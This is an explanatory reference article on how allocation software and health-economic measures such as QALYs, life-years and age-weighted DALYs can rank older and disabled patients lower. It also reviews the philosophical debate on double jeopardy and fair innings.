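# Harm from Narrow Goals in AI Systems That Allocate Health Care

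## How a health goal becomes a ranking of patients

Hospitals, insurers and public health services cannot give every patient everything that might help, so some use software to decide who comes first. The software may rank people waiting for a donated liver, set the hours of help a disabled person gets at home, or pick patients for extra nursing. To rank people, it needs a quantity to compare them by, and some of these systems do harm because that quantity is too narrow. The quantity may leave out something patients are owed, or be a poor proxy for what the designers wanted.

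Suppose a health service wants to get the most health from a fixed budget. Treating a patient costs c and adds g years of life, and the service must choose the patients who give the largest total g while keeping total c within the budget. Apart from small adjustments where the money runs out, the solution is to rank everyone by g divided by c and treat patients from the top of the list down. Say an operation costs £20,000 and gives a 30-year-old another 20 years, which is £1,000 per year gained. The same operation gives an 85-year-old two years, and a longer hospital stay raises the cost to £30,000, or £15,000 per year gained. If the money runs out at patients whose extra years cost £10,000 each, the 85-year-old gets nothing. Care for the old and infirm ranks as poor value even though nobody wrote a rule about age.

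ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, raises this worry in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), guidance based on principles agreed by a World Health Organization expert group. The guidance describes resources moving towards younger, healthier people, who show the greatest net benefit, and away from costly procedures for the elderly. It adds that an AI technology trained to "maximize global health" may use most of its resources to keep healthy people healthy. That goes further than the example above, because sick people of any age would lose out. ITU presents this as a possibility and cites no real system, so it is best taken as an illustration.

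The blog Duck of Minerva makes the point more generally. If a system optimises a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. In the budget example, the objective depends only on years and pounds, so nothing in it stops the share of operations that goes to people over 80 from falling to zero.

Like utilitarianism, the system in the scenario adds up benefits across people and chooses the largest total. Utilitarianism holds that the right choice produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally, but the system counts only years of life. It leaves out, for instance, the fear of people who learn that the hospital may turn them away at 85, which a utilitarian would have to count. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* (Küçükuncular, 2026) defends a version of the theory that judges public rules by their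 long-run effect on welfare. On that account, Britain's National Health Service has good utilitarian reasons to treat people by need in ordinary times, because doing so sustains public trust. A utilitarian can therefore object to the system.

### From a stated goal to a decision

It takes several choices to turn the goal "do the most good with our intensive-care beds" into a decision about which patient gets a bed, and people make most of those choices long before the patient arrives.

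A computer can't act on a goal stated in a policy until designers turn it into an objective, which is a quantity for the system to maximise or minimise. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that a system that helps to allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money must trade off life span, quality of life and fertility, whether or not anyone makes the trade-offs explicit. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on allocation algorithms, most of them about health care. Their objectives included getting the best outcomes after treatment, putting the most vulnerable first, minimising waiting time or cost, and maximising doctors' satisfaction. Even for the same shortage of beds, designers can either fix the number of beds and minimise the wait, or fix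 an acceptable wait and minimise the number of beds. Only about a third of the 75 papers considered ethical issues in choosing the goal.

Most of what people care about in medicine can't be measured directly, so the objective usually contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The best known is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Sometimes this happens because people game the measure. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) mentions reports from homelessness services in Los Angeles of people misstating their circumstances to get a more favourable score.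 It can also happen when nobody cheats, because a program that picks the highest scores will tend to pick people whose scores overstate the benefit.

The next step is prediction, because nobody knows in advance how long a patient will live. A learned model is one that a computer has fitted to past records to predict a recorded outcome, called the target variable, such as survival at one year or next year's cost. It then estimates that outcome for new patients. If the objective is life-years gained (expected years of life with treatment minus expected years without it), each patient's gain depends on two estimates, and no record can confirm both, because the patient either had the treatment or did not. Das calls this problem particularly difficult and notes that data may be scarce on kinds of people who seldom received a service in the past. If doctors have rarely offered a treatment to the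 very old, the estimate of its effect is therefore likely to be weakest for them.

Not every system learns from data in this way. Some are statistical scores, which add up points for a few measurements. Intensive-care units have used one such score, SOFA, for decades to grade the severity of illness and predict death. ITU says SOFA is not an AI system, although a machine-learning version, DeepSOFA, exists. Other systems are fixed sets of rules written by hand. The kind of system affects how one finds and repairs a fault, but it matters less for the ethics. According to a University of Miami research proposal on computer-guided triage (sorting patients by priority when not all can be treated), the ethical issues are in most respects independent of the kind of software.

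The allocation rule turns estimates into decisions. One such rule is "offer the bed to the patient with the highest score", and another would be "draw lots among everyone above a minimum score". The last step is the action, in which a patient gets the bed or does not. At this step a doctor or official may have an override, which is the power to replace the system's result in an individual case. In 2022 the ITU judged that health care had not yet "fully transferred" decisions to machines, though a more autonomous system could also carry out the action.

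### One treatment place, three patients

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the early choices. Three patients need treatment, but there is only one place. Patient A is 30, Patient B is 78, and Patient C is 45 and disabled. For simplicity, each patient's quality weight is the same with and without treatment.

| | A, aged 30 | B, aged 78 | C, aged 45, disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
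| Expected years without treatment | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected years with treatment | 30 | 6.5 | 23 |
| Life-years gained | 20 | 6 | **22** |
| Quality weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| QALYs gained | **20** | 5.4 | 11 |
| Years gained within the first five | 0.2 | **3.9** | 3.5 |

If the objective is life-years gained, C ranks first with 22. If it is QALYs, each of C's years counts for half, so C drops to 11 and A ranks first with 20. The last row shortens the time horizon, the period over which the system counts benefit, to five years. A would probably survive most of that period without treatment, say 4.7 years compared with 4.9 with it, so treating A gains only 0.2. B now ranks first with a gain of 3.9 years (from 0.5 to 4.4), ahead of C with 3.5 (from 1 to 4.5).

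All three rankings use the same facts about the same people, and each is correct by its own measure. The oldest patient loses under two of the objectives and wins under the third, so a narrow goal does not necessarily hurt older patients. It may hurt younger ones instead. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* examines the charge that a statistical score with a five-year horizon does this. Still, QALYs tend to disadvantage older people. *The application of the QALY measure in the assessment of the effects*, a literature review, attributes this to their shorter life expectancy and poorer average health. Whether it is unfair has long been disputed.

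Changing the allocation rule can just as easily change who gets the place. Das, following the political theorist Jon Elster, lists three principles by which institutions share out scarce goods according to people's welfare: give to those who are worst off beforehand, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who will gain most. If welfare is measured in expected years, the place goes to B, A and C respectively. Real institutions use all three principles. Organ programmes often put the sickest first, even where transplanting healthier patients earlier would give better results overall. Das suggests this is because people do not want to feel that society could abandon them. Emergency triage prioritises those who will gain most, so it passes over people who will recover without help and people who cannot be saved.

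When there is more than one place, the number of people treated also matters. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* asks readers to choose between one person with 30 years ahead and several with ten years each. An objective that counts years ranks the one person above a group of two (30 years against 20) but below a group of four (30 against 40). An objective that counts lives ranks the group first in both cases.

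None of these choices is hard to program. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) discusses software that matches patients who have willing but incompatible donors. It argues that those who build the system should be closely involved in setting the weights in its objective and should understand their consequences. The researcher's job, on this view, includes more than changing the weights, even if that may look like all it takes to put younger patients ahead of older ones.

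### Scarcity and three kinds of failure

Whoever gets the place, two of the three patients go without. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which proposes a framework for health-care AI under scarcity, argues that a wrong allocation also displaces care that would have done more good elsewhere. Treating people in order of arrival still determines who goes without, partly by who could get to the hospital early. So a refusal, even one that ends in death, does not by itself prove that a system did harm.

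There is no agreed classification of what that something might be. This reference uses its own classification to separate complaints that call for different remedies.

A system may fail to meet its own goal. ITU describes a medical institution in California that allocated its early Covid-19 vaccines by a fixed formula with no learned component. Very few doses went to the staff most likely to catch the disease, while higher-ranked doctors at low risk came ahead of them. This result defeated the formula's purpose, so people can object to it without a theory of justice. A learned model can fail in the same way through its target variable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an American programme for patients with high needs that used predicted cost as a proxy for need. In such cases the designers and their critics want the same thing, and a better proxy may satisfy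 both.

A system may also meet its goal exactly but ignore a claim that the goal left out, as in the opening scenario. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* treats health maximisation and allocation according to need as two separate values, and argues that no single value can reliably rank distributions plausibly. If that is right, B, who will die in about six months without treatment, has a claim that is not measured by total life-years. More accurate predictions would only make it more certain that B is refused treatment. But this kind of complaint is also the most open to dispute, because a defender of the goal can reply that B has no such claim, or that the life-years other patients would gain outweigh it.

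Eckersley thinks the problem is having a single objective at all. He draws on proofs that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a handful of ethical conditions that nearly everyone accepts, and he concludes that systems with high stakes for human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. The proofs mostly compare populations of different sizes, so they bear only indirectly on a choice among three people who already exist. A simpler part of his argument applies more directly. Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so a system that scores patients will always rank them, even when a thoughtful person would be torn.

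The remaining failure is an error that nobody can correct. Every system will be wrong about some individuals. For example, C's records may be out of date, and a true quality weight of 0.95 would give C 20.9 QALYs and the place. A doctor who can see the mistake and override the system may be able to stop the harm. ITU calls for "contestation rights" for people affected by such decisions, and it explains why a formal right may not be enough. A doctor can argue a case with a colleague but not with an algorithm. Clinicians are also prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it.

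All three failures should be compared with how well patients fared under whatever the system replaced, and human judgement is not an especially high standard. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle, later known as the "God committee", decided who would get dialysis. According to a historical account that Das quotes, it relied heavily on criteria of social worth that favoured the better-off. ITU accepts that people can decide less fairly than machines, and that leaving a decision to people when a machine makes it better can harm or kill patients. Esnaashari and colleagues found that optimisation often cut waiting times or raised success rates, by as much as half in some papers. Hospitals might well see smaller gains than these research papers report. The papers also measure success by the objectives they chose, so a system could achieve such a gain while treating B worse than the old queue did.

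## How counting life-years and quality of life ranks the old and the disabled

Patient B, aged 78, lost the treatment place under two objectives that health economists use widely, life-years gained and QALYs gained. Both put older people at a disadvantage because they have fewer years left to gain. QALYs also put people with lasting disabilities at a disadvantage, because they may gain as many years as anyone else but each year counts for less.

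The QALY came out of studies of kidney failure in the 1970s. According to *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*, it was not designed for decisions about individual patients, and its main users are agencies that decide which treatments are worth funding. A program that scores individual patients by QALYs gained therefore uses the measure outside its intended purpose, whether the scores come from a learned model or a table of averages.

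### Fewer years left to gain

Write L(a) for the number of years that people of age a can expect to live. A patient of that age would live T₀ years without treatment and T₁ years with it. Medicine seldom gives patients longer lives than other people of their age, so T₁ is at most about L(a), and therefore

life-years gained = T₁ − T₀ ≤ L(a).

In Britain, L(a) is roughly 52 years at age 30 and 9 years at age 80. A perfect cure for an 80-year-old who would otherwise die today therefore adds about nine years. A treatment that gives a 30-year-old ten more years ranks higher at the same cost, even though that patient then dies at 40. Hiding patients' ages from the program would change little, because any accurate forecast of T₁ has to reflect age, and a learned model can often infer age from the rest of a medical record.

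In *QALYfying the value of life*, the philosopher John Harris (1987) argued that QALYs always give a reason to prefer care for newborns and children over every branch of medicine that treats people later in life. He granted that QALYs count the years a treatment would add, not the years a patient has left, so an older patient can outrank a younger one who would do nearly as well untreated. But many treatments save lives, even ones as simple as a timely antibiotic, and the younger patient nearly always has more years to gain from them.

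For QALYs the gain is q₁T₁ − q₀T₀, where q₁ and q₀ are the quality weights with and without treatment. No weight exceeds 1, so the limit L(a) still applies to a treatment that saves a life. In practice the limit is lower, because illness accumulates with age. *Health and Economic Impacts of Eight Different Dietary Salt Reduction Interventions*, a simulation study from New Zealand that used fixed weights, put the average level of disability among Māori women aged 60 to 64 at 0.288, so an extra year of life for that group could count for at most 0.712. The study compared salt policies and did not deny anyone care, but an allocation program that used the same figure would rank these women lower because of illnesses unrelated to the treatment.

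Economists usually discount later benefits, which works in older people's favour. *Global Burden of Disease and Risk Factors* (Lopez, Mathers, Ezzati and colleagues, 2006) reports that an American expert panel recommended a rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate the 30-year-old's 52 years shrink to about 26 and the 80-year-old's nine years to about eight, so the younger patient's advantage falls from nearly six to one to a little over three to one. Defenders of discounting were worried about how a health service would spend its money, rather than about fairness to the old. They thought that without discounting it would have to spend everything on research and on wiping out diseases, since those benefits go on for ever.

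### Years that count for less

Disability lowers a patient's rank even when age and life expectancy are the same. Suppose two people of 50 need an operation to survive, and each would then live 30 years. One of them is blind and would remain blind after the operation. Beckstead and Ord's *Bubbles under the wallpaper* gives 0.5 as a weight that researchers commonly assign to blindness. At that weight, the operation gains 30 QALYs for the sighted patient and 15 for the blind one, who would need to live another 60 years to gain 30.

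Counting QALYs puts disabled patients at a disadvantage only when the disability lasts. If treatment relieves the disability itself, a low starting quality of life raises the patient's priority. Raising someone's quality of life from 0.4 to 0.8 for ten years gains 4 QALYs, while someone who starts at 0.9 can gain at most 1 in the same period. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of philosophy course notes, reports that the measure's defenders rely on this point, which is fair. The harm to disabled people occurs mostly in life-saving care, where treatment leaves the disability unchanged.

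### Whose answers set the weights

The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, interviewers describe a state of health and ask how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers "seven" gives it a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The interviewer varies p until the respondent finds the two equally good, and that value of p is the weight. The two methods can produce different weights for the same state, because people who dislike risk will give higher weights in the gamble, and people who care little about distant years will give up more of them in the trade-off, which lowers the weight.

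Nobody could interview every patient this way, so health services use a short questionnaire. The most common, EQ-5D, asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five levels of severity for each, it can describe 3,125 states. Members of the public, rather than the patients, value a sample of these states, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

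According to *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, the argument for asking the public is that public money pays for the care. But most respondents have never lived with the condition they are valuing. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that patients usually consider their own lives well worth living, even in states that the public rates as worse than being dead. Such states get negative weights. At a weight of −0.1, ten more years of life count as a loss of one QALY, so a program that maximised QALYs would withhold a life-saving treatment from a patient in such a state even if the treatment were free.

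Asking patients instead would remove much of that problem but create another. If wheelchair users rate their lives at 0.9, saving one of them counts for nearly as much as saving anyone else, but a cure for paralysis gains only 0.1 a year and looks like poor value. The choice of method matters as well. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) describes 16 years of competing sets of the related weights used to measure the burden of disease. The people who made them differed over whom to ask, how to describe the health states and how to value them.

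### The double jeopardy objection

Harris accepts QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for one patient. Most people might prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But he argues that a person who faces either three uncomfortable years or immediate death need not agree that a stranger who could have one healthy year should live instead.

Harris imagines seven people who will all die without treatment. Six would gain one year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of the others. The same money could treat five of the others, who would gain five years in total, so a ranking by QALYs per pound puts George first. Harris calls this sacrificing six lives for one, although at those prices George's operation displaces only five others. He thinks the value of a life is mainly its value to the person living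 it, and that a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many years.

Harris's best-known argument concerns an accident victim who would survive treatment with paraplegia. Her injury lowers her expected quality of life, which then counts against her when she needs care to stay alive. Harris calls this "a sort of double jeopardy". Küçükuncular, who defends a form of utilitarianism, takes the objection seriously because a policy that discounts disabled people's years seems to break the utilitarian rule that everyone counts equally. A utilitarian can answer that the rule requires equal weight for equal benefits and that the benefits here are unequal, but this answer depends on accepting the quality weights.

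Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, accept that the effect is real and deny that it is unfair. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rational egoists in that position, they argue, would want the system to save a life when survival is most in the interests of the person saved. The Pomona notes find this step too quick and rebuild it as a calculation. Otto and Richard both need a heart. Otto would live 20 years with it and Richard 38, both in full health. Someone with an even chance of being either man can expect

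0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 38 = 19 years

if the heart always goes to the patient who gains most, and

0.5 × (0.5 × 20) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 38) = 14.5 years

if a coin decides. Nothing in this calculation mentions disability. If it works, it supports preferring younger patients just as much as it supports preferring non-disabled ones.

Harris replied that everyone who wants to live has an equal interest in going on living, so someone choosing behind the veil can't suppose that Richard's interest is greater. He also claimed that a lottery makes everyone eligible for survival, while QALYs make only half the population eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues (1996), in *Another peep behind the veil*, seem to have the better argument on this second point, because a person who is certain of having a 50 per cent chance still has only a 50 per cent chance. Harris's first reply is harder to dismiss, because the calculation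 depends on a claim he denies, that 38 years are worth nearly twice as much as 20 to the person who would live them. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the rule with the least bad worst outcome, but that is little help here because the worst outcome under either rule is that someone dies.

*The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014) argues instead that preferring treatments that help patients more is not discrimination, and that people should direct their outrage at the unfairness of the world rather than at the policy. This view fits common sense in extreme cases. Few people would toss a coin to choose between a patient who will live another month and one who will live forty years, and Harris concedes that a reprieve of hours or days may not be worth having. The view is less persuasive about a patient who has been disabled since birth. She never had the even chance of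 being someone else that the veil of ignorance assumes, and it isn't obvious why a gamble she did not take should decide whether she gets treatment.

### Two cases in which age was an explicit weight

So far, age has affected rankings only through life expectancy. Two public bodies included age itself in their calculations, each using a fixed formula with no learned component.

The first case is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which measures health lost. It adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Researchers use it to compare diseases and countries, not patients. The original Global Burden of Disease study, for 1990, also multiplied each year lived at age x by

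C x e^(−βx), with β = 0.04 and C = 0.1658.

This function peaks at x = 1/β, or age 25, where a year counts as 1.52. A year at age 5 counts as about 0.68 and a year at 80 as about 0.54, roughly a third of the peak. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, explained that the function reflects how the young and the elderly depend on adults. Lopez and colleagues add that several surveys had found that the public preferred years lived by young adults, though not all did.

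The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson rejected the age weights as inequitable, holding that every year of life has equal value. Murray answered, in a paper with Acharya, that age weights are not unfair in themselves because everyone potentially lives through every age. This argument works best for a rule that covers people's whole lives. Someone who is already 80 when the rule takes effect is disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it earlier. Other critics pointed out that the formula also did not match public opinion. It valued a newborn's life about the same as a 20-year-old's, while survey data suggested a fourfold difference.

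Lopez and colleagues found that age weights cut the share of the disease burden borne by people aged 60 and over in low- and middle-income countries from 21 to 13 per cent. Both figures include discounting, which raises the older group's share, and with both adjustments the share was close to what it would have been with neither. The ranking of diseases barely changed. According to the World Health Organization's page *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, the 2001–2 study dropped the age weights and the 2004 update restored them. The Global Burden of Disease 2010 study abandoned both age weights and discounting, and later rounds have followed it. A death at 25 still counts for much more than a death at 80 because more expected years are lost.

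The other case comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which puts a money value on deaths that its rules would prevent. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $37 for a reduction in pollution that prevents one death among them. Economists call the total, $3.7 million, the value of a statistical life. The EPA had traditionally used one value for all ages. But in alternative calculations for two studies, it used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million, or 37 per cent less, for older people, as Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies*. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* says these studies were behind the Clear Skies plan on air pollution and a rule on snowmobiles.

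Opponents called the method the "senior death discount". On 7 May 2003, EPA head Christie Whitman announced that the agency had stopped using it and had never based a decision on it. *EPA to Stop Analysis Devaluing Worth of Elderly* (O'Brien, 2003) reports that she said the method came from the White House budget office and that the EPA's scientific experts had not reviewed it. The article also reports that the analysis had helped explain the benefits of Clear Skies to Congress.

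The effect of the discount itself is hard to determine. Carol Browner, Whitman's predecessor, said that the estimated benefits of one air pollution rule were $77 billion under the traditional method and $8 billion under a method based on life expectancy and other cautious assumptions. Even if applied to every life saved, a 37 per cent discount would cut the total by at most 37 per cent, so most of a fall that large must have come from the other changes.

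Some evidence supported the discount. Aldy and Viscusi, two economists at Harvard, estimated the value of a statistical life at $2.5 million to $3.0 million for a 60-year-old, less than half the figure for people in their thirties. But these estimates reflect how much money people accept to take small risks or pay to avoid them, and a government may owe its older citizens more than that. The usual defence of rationing is also weaker here, because the EPA's lower value for a 75-year-old's life didn't free a hospital bed for anyone younger. It only made a rule that protects everyone look less worthwhile. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* similarly argues that regulators can protect both the old and the young.

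Age still affected the calculations. John Graham, the White House official responsible, remained committed to counting years of life. He argued that this could sometimes help the elderly, because it distinguishes a rule that gives them five or ten more years from one that gives them a single year. Senator Joe Lieberman complained, in a letter in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), that counting this way would continue to bias decisions against older people. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes guidance that the budget office issued that September, which tells agencies not to vary the value of a statistical life by age, but to consider presenting results in life-years as well. The Biden administration replaced this guidance in 2023,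 and the Trump administration restored it in 2025. An analyst who follows it can't directly assign a lower value to a 75-year-old's life, but saving that life still counts for less when results are measured in life-years, because a 75-year-old has fewer years left.

### Repairs to the measure

The simplest way to stop quality weights from counting against disabled people is to ignore the weights when a treatment saves a life. Beckstead and Ord use an example to show a drawback of this approach. Alice and Beth, both 20, will soon die of a disease unless treated, and there are resources to treat only one of them. Beth could have either of two treatments, one giving her 35 years in full health and the other 60 years with blindness. After much thought, she strongly prefers the first. The QALY column uses Beckstead and Ord's weight of 0.5 for blindness.

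| Option | Result | QALYs | Years, counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice lives 45 years, blind | 22.5 | 45 |
| Y | Beth lives 60 years, blind | 30 | **60** |
| Z | Beth lives 35 years in full health | **35** | 35 |

Ranking the options by QALYs puts Z first. Choosing Z over X looks like discrimination against Alice, since she would live ten years longer than Beth and loses only because she would be blind. Counting every year equally, whatever its quality, puts Y first, but Beth likes Y less than Z, and Y does nothing for Alice. Y seems better than X because it gives a larger benefit of the same kind, Z seems better than Y because Beth prefers it, and X seems better than Z because choosing Z discriminates. These three judgements form a cycle, so any consistent ranking has to reject at least one of them.

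Beckstead and Ord also test a compromise in which the patient with the most years to gain wins the right to treatment and then picks the treatment she wants. Beth wins and picks Z. But if someone drops the vial for Y, which nobody was going to use, the right passes to Alice. They find this absurd and argue that lotteries run into a version of the same problem. They conclude that, given the alternatives, it is far from clear that the objection about disability should lead anyone to give up QALYs.

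The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses whether drug prices are reasonable, uses a partial fix called equal value of life-years gained. It gives every year that a treatment adds to life the same weight, about 0.85, whatever the patients' disabilities. A drug that gives blind patients five more years therefore scores the same as one that gives sighted patients five more years. Improvements in quality of life during the years patients would have lived anyway still get the ordinary quality weights. The fix still leaves older people at a disadvantage, because they have fewer years to gain.

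The alternative measure also doesn't distinguish between added years in good health and added years in bad health. John, Millum and Wasserman discuss a general form of this problem, the "QALY trap", in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*. If saving a disabled person's life counts for exactly as much as saving anyone else's, then saving that life and also curing the disability can't count for more, so the cure appears to be worth nothing. The institute publishes both results to avoid relying on either measure alone, and leaves the decision to readers. American law restricts some uses of QALYs, which gives insurers there another reason to want the alternative.

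In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, still uses QALYs, but since 2022 its severity modifier has given them extra weight when a treatment is for a condition that takes away a large amount of health. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under existing care with those of the general population of the same age and sex. The difference is the absolute shortfall, and dividing it by what the general population can expect gives the proportional shortfall. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained from a treatment by 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 85 per cent, and by 1.7 if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 95 per cent. NICE applies this fixed rule to whole groups of patients and does not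 use it to rank individuals.

The modifier helps some older patients, but many of them cannot meet the absolute test. Suppose people aged 85 can expect 4 more QALYs and an illness leaves them with 0.5. They have lost 3.5 QALYs, or 88 per cent, so their treatment gets the 1.2 multiplier. Without the proportional test, it would get no extra weight. People aged 30 who can expect 42 QALYs, and whose illness leaves them with 22, have lost less than half. Their treatment still gets the 1.7 multiplier, because they have lost 20 QALYs and the absolute test's threshold is 18. The modifier changes little for someone with a lasting disability who needs treatment for an unrelated disease, since each year saved still counts at the lower weight.

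The government announced in December 2025 that NICE's usual limit would rise from between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY to between £25,000 and £35,000. A higher limit allows NICE to approve more treatments, including some for older or disabled people who would otherwise have gone without, but it doesn't change how QALYs rank older and disabled people.

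## The arguments over giving older people less

Some philosophers and economists think that a health service should put younger people first when it can't treat everyone. If they are right, Patient B's low rank under life-years and QALYs may be fair. But they start from different premises, many of which are not utilitarian, and they would not all build the same system.

### The utilitarian case

The utilitarian argument is that saving a life does more good the longer and better the person then lives. Older people usually have fewer years ahead of them, so on this view a hospital that can save only one of two patients should usually save the younger one.

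Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, apply utilitarianism to two invented patients who both need the last ventilator. Alessandro is a 68-year-old doctor with moderate lung disease, and Jason is a 52-year-old businessman who was healthy until he caught Covid-19. Jason gets the ventilator because he will probably live longer. If Jason were likely to die sooner, it would go to Alessandro. On this view, age matters only as a rough guide to how many years a patient will gain.

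The chance of recovery and the length of treatment can outweigh age, so an older patient with good odds and a short stay can outrank a younger one. Treating ten patients who each have a 90 per cent chance of recovery saves nine lives, while treating ten with a 10 per cent chance saves one. A patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks uses time that could treat four patients who need it for a week each.

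Older people have fewer years left on average, but doctors may rely on that average too heavily. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* found only a moderate correlation between patients' age in years and their biological age. Yet age in years was the only significant factor associated with not getting an intensive-care bed. That should concern a utilitarian, because a fit 80-year-old may gain more from intensive care than a frail 65-year-old. A learned model that predicted survival accurately might help the fit 80-year-old, though it would still rank most people of that age low.

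Savulescu and colleagues answer the charge of discrimination by arguing that acting on an accurate prediction is no worse than isolating travellers because of where they have been. They also give utilitarians a reason to hold back, which is that a policy that adds to a group's existing disadvantage may do long-term damage that outweighs the extra years of life. That damage is hard to estimate, so the utilitarian verdict on older people is less certain than it first looks. They use utilitarianism to show what is lost when other values take priority, and don't claim that it is the whole of ethics.

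The argument also applies to public spending. *Healthcare Priorities* calls a preference for the young "microageism" at the bedside and "macroageism" in public health, and says that people propose the first more often. Savulescu and colleagues apply the utilitarian argument to both. On that argument, saving one young person for 50 years does as much good as saving about five people aged 78, the average age of those who died of Covid-19 in Italy. They cite an estimate that a $1 trillion American stimulus package would cost between $75,000 and $650,000 per QALY, when the usual upper limit for a treatment is about $100,000. As with the EPA's discount, the argument is weaker for public spending than at the bedside unless someone can say where the savings would go.

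### Fair innings

The fair innings argument takes its name from cricket, where a batter who has scored well has had a good innings. Harris gave a well-known statement of it in *The Value of Life* (1985), which Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* quotes and examines. According to the argument, everyone can reasonably expect a certain span of life. Death is a misfortune for anyone who wants to go on living, but it is also a tragedy for someone who has not had that span. If two people need the same treatment to survive and only one can have it, denying it to the one who has not had that span is therefore more unfair. So the lives of people who have reached or nearly reached old age should not be prolonged when this would deprive others of the chance to reach it.

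The fair innings argument seeks equality between whole lives, and it can favour the young even when that lowers the total benefit. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* gives the example of a choice between five more years for a 40-year-old and six for a 70-year-old. Other things being equal, a utilitarian chooses the 70-year-old and a supporter of fair innings chooses the 40-year-old. The article quotes Kappel and Sandøe, who compare extending the lives of the old instead of the young to giving money to the rich instead of the poor. It also argues that the relevant age is the one at which a patient would die without treatment, not the patient's present age. On this view, a 30-year-old with a slow disease that will kill her at 72 has a weaker claim than a 60-year-old who will die this week.

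How far the argument goes depends on what people have a right to. If they have a right to lives of equal length, anyone who outlives the norm has had more than their share, and Wagland notes that this could imply compulsory euthanasia. If the younger patient always comes first, a hospital must save a 35-year-old before a 36-year-old, although neither has had a full life, a kind of choice Harris found invidious. Wagland thinks the most plausible version sets a minimum lifespan and gives priority to people who have not reached it. But any exact minimum is arbitrary, and if it were 70, a patient's claim would weaken sharply on their 70th birthday.

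Davies (2015), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, describes a proposal by the philosopher Greg Bognar that avoids a sharp age cutoff. Under this proposal, people's claims to more years of life weaken gradually as they get older. A 35-year-old still has priority over a 36-year-old, but the difference is so small that almost any other consideration would outweigh it.

The health economist Alan Williams (1997) wanted to put fair innings into the calculations of a health service. As *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* explains, he proposed counting a year of life for more when it goes to someone who would otherwise fall short of a fair innings. That calls for an equity weight, a multiplier on the benefit. A simple weight of this kind, chosen here for illustration, is

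w = (F / E)^r,

where F is a fair innings, E is the lifetime total the patient will reach without treatment, and r sets how much the system cares about inequality. If r is 0, everyone's years count equally, as they do for a utilitarian. Take F as 75 and suppose that the 40-year-old and the 70-year-old would both die now without treatment. With r at 1, the younger patient's five years count as 9.4 and the older patient's six years count as 6.4. The younger patient comes first whenever r is above about 0.33.

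Williams counted quality of life as well as length toward a fair innings, so someone who reached 70 after a lifetime of illness might not have had one. If someone has been disabled since birth, with a quality weight of q, both her gain from treatment and her lifetime total are multiplied by q. With r at 1, the two effects cancel, and her extra years count for as much as anyone's. This removes the disadvantage Harris called double jeopardy, but only fully for people disabled from birth. The formula's treatment of women is harder to accept. Because women live longer than men on average, it would put a man ahead of a woman of the same age for a hip replacement that helps both equally.

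Williams accepted that he would lose under his own proposal. *One and done?* quotes him as writing that it called for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had enjoyed good health all their lives. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* summarises the underlying idea as the view that people who get less than a fair innings are "cheated" and people who get more are living on "borrowed time".

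Rivlin (2000), in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, concludes that the argument should not justify denying treatment to elderly patients. Rivlin raises, among other issues, the difference between unfairness and misfortune. This difference counts against the word "cheated", because nobody cheats a person who dies of leukaemia at 20. A supporter of the argument can accept this and still say that a health service responds to bad luck fairly or unfairly when it decides whom to treat.

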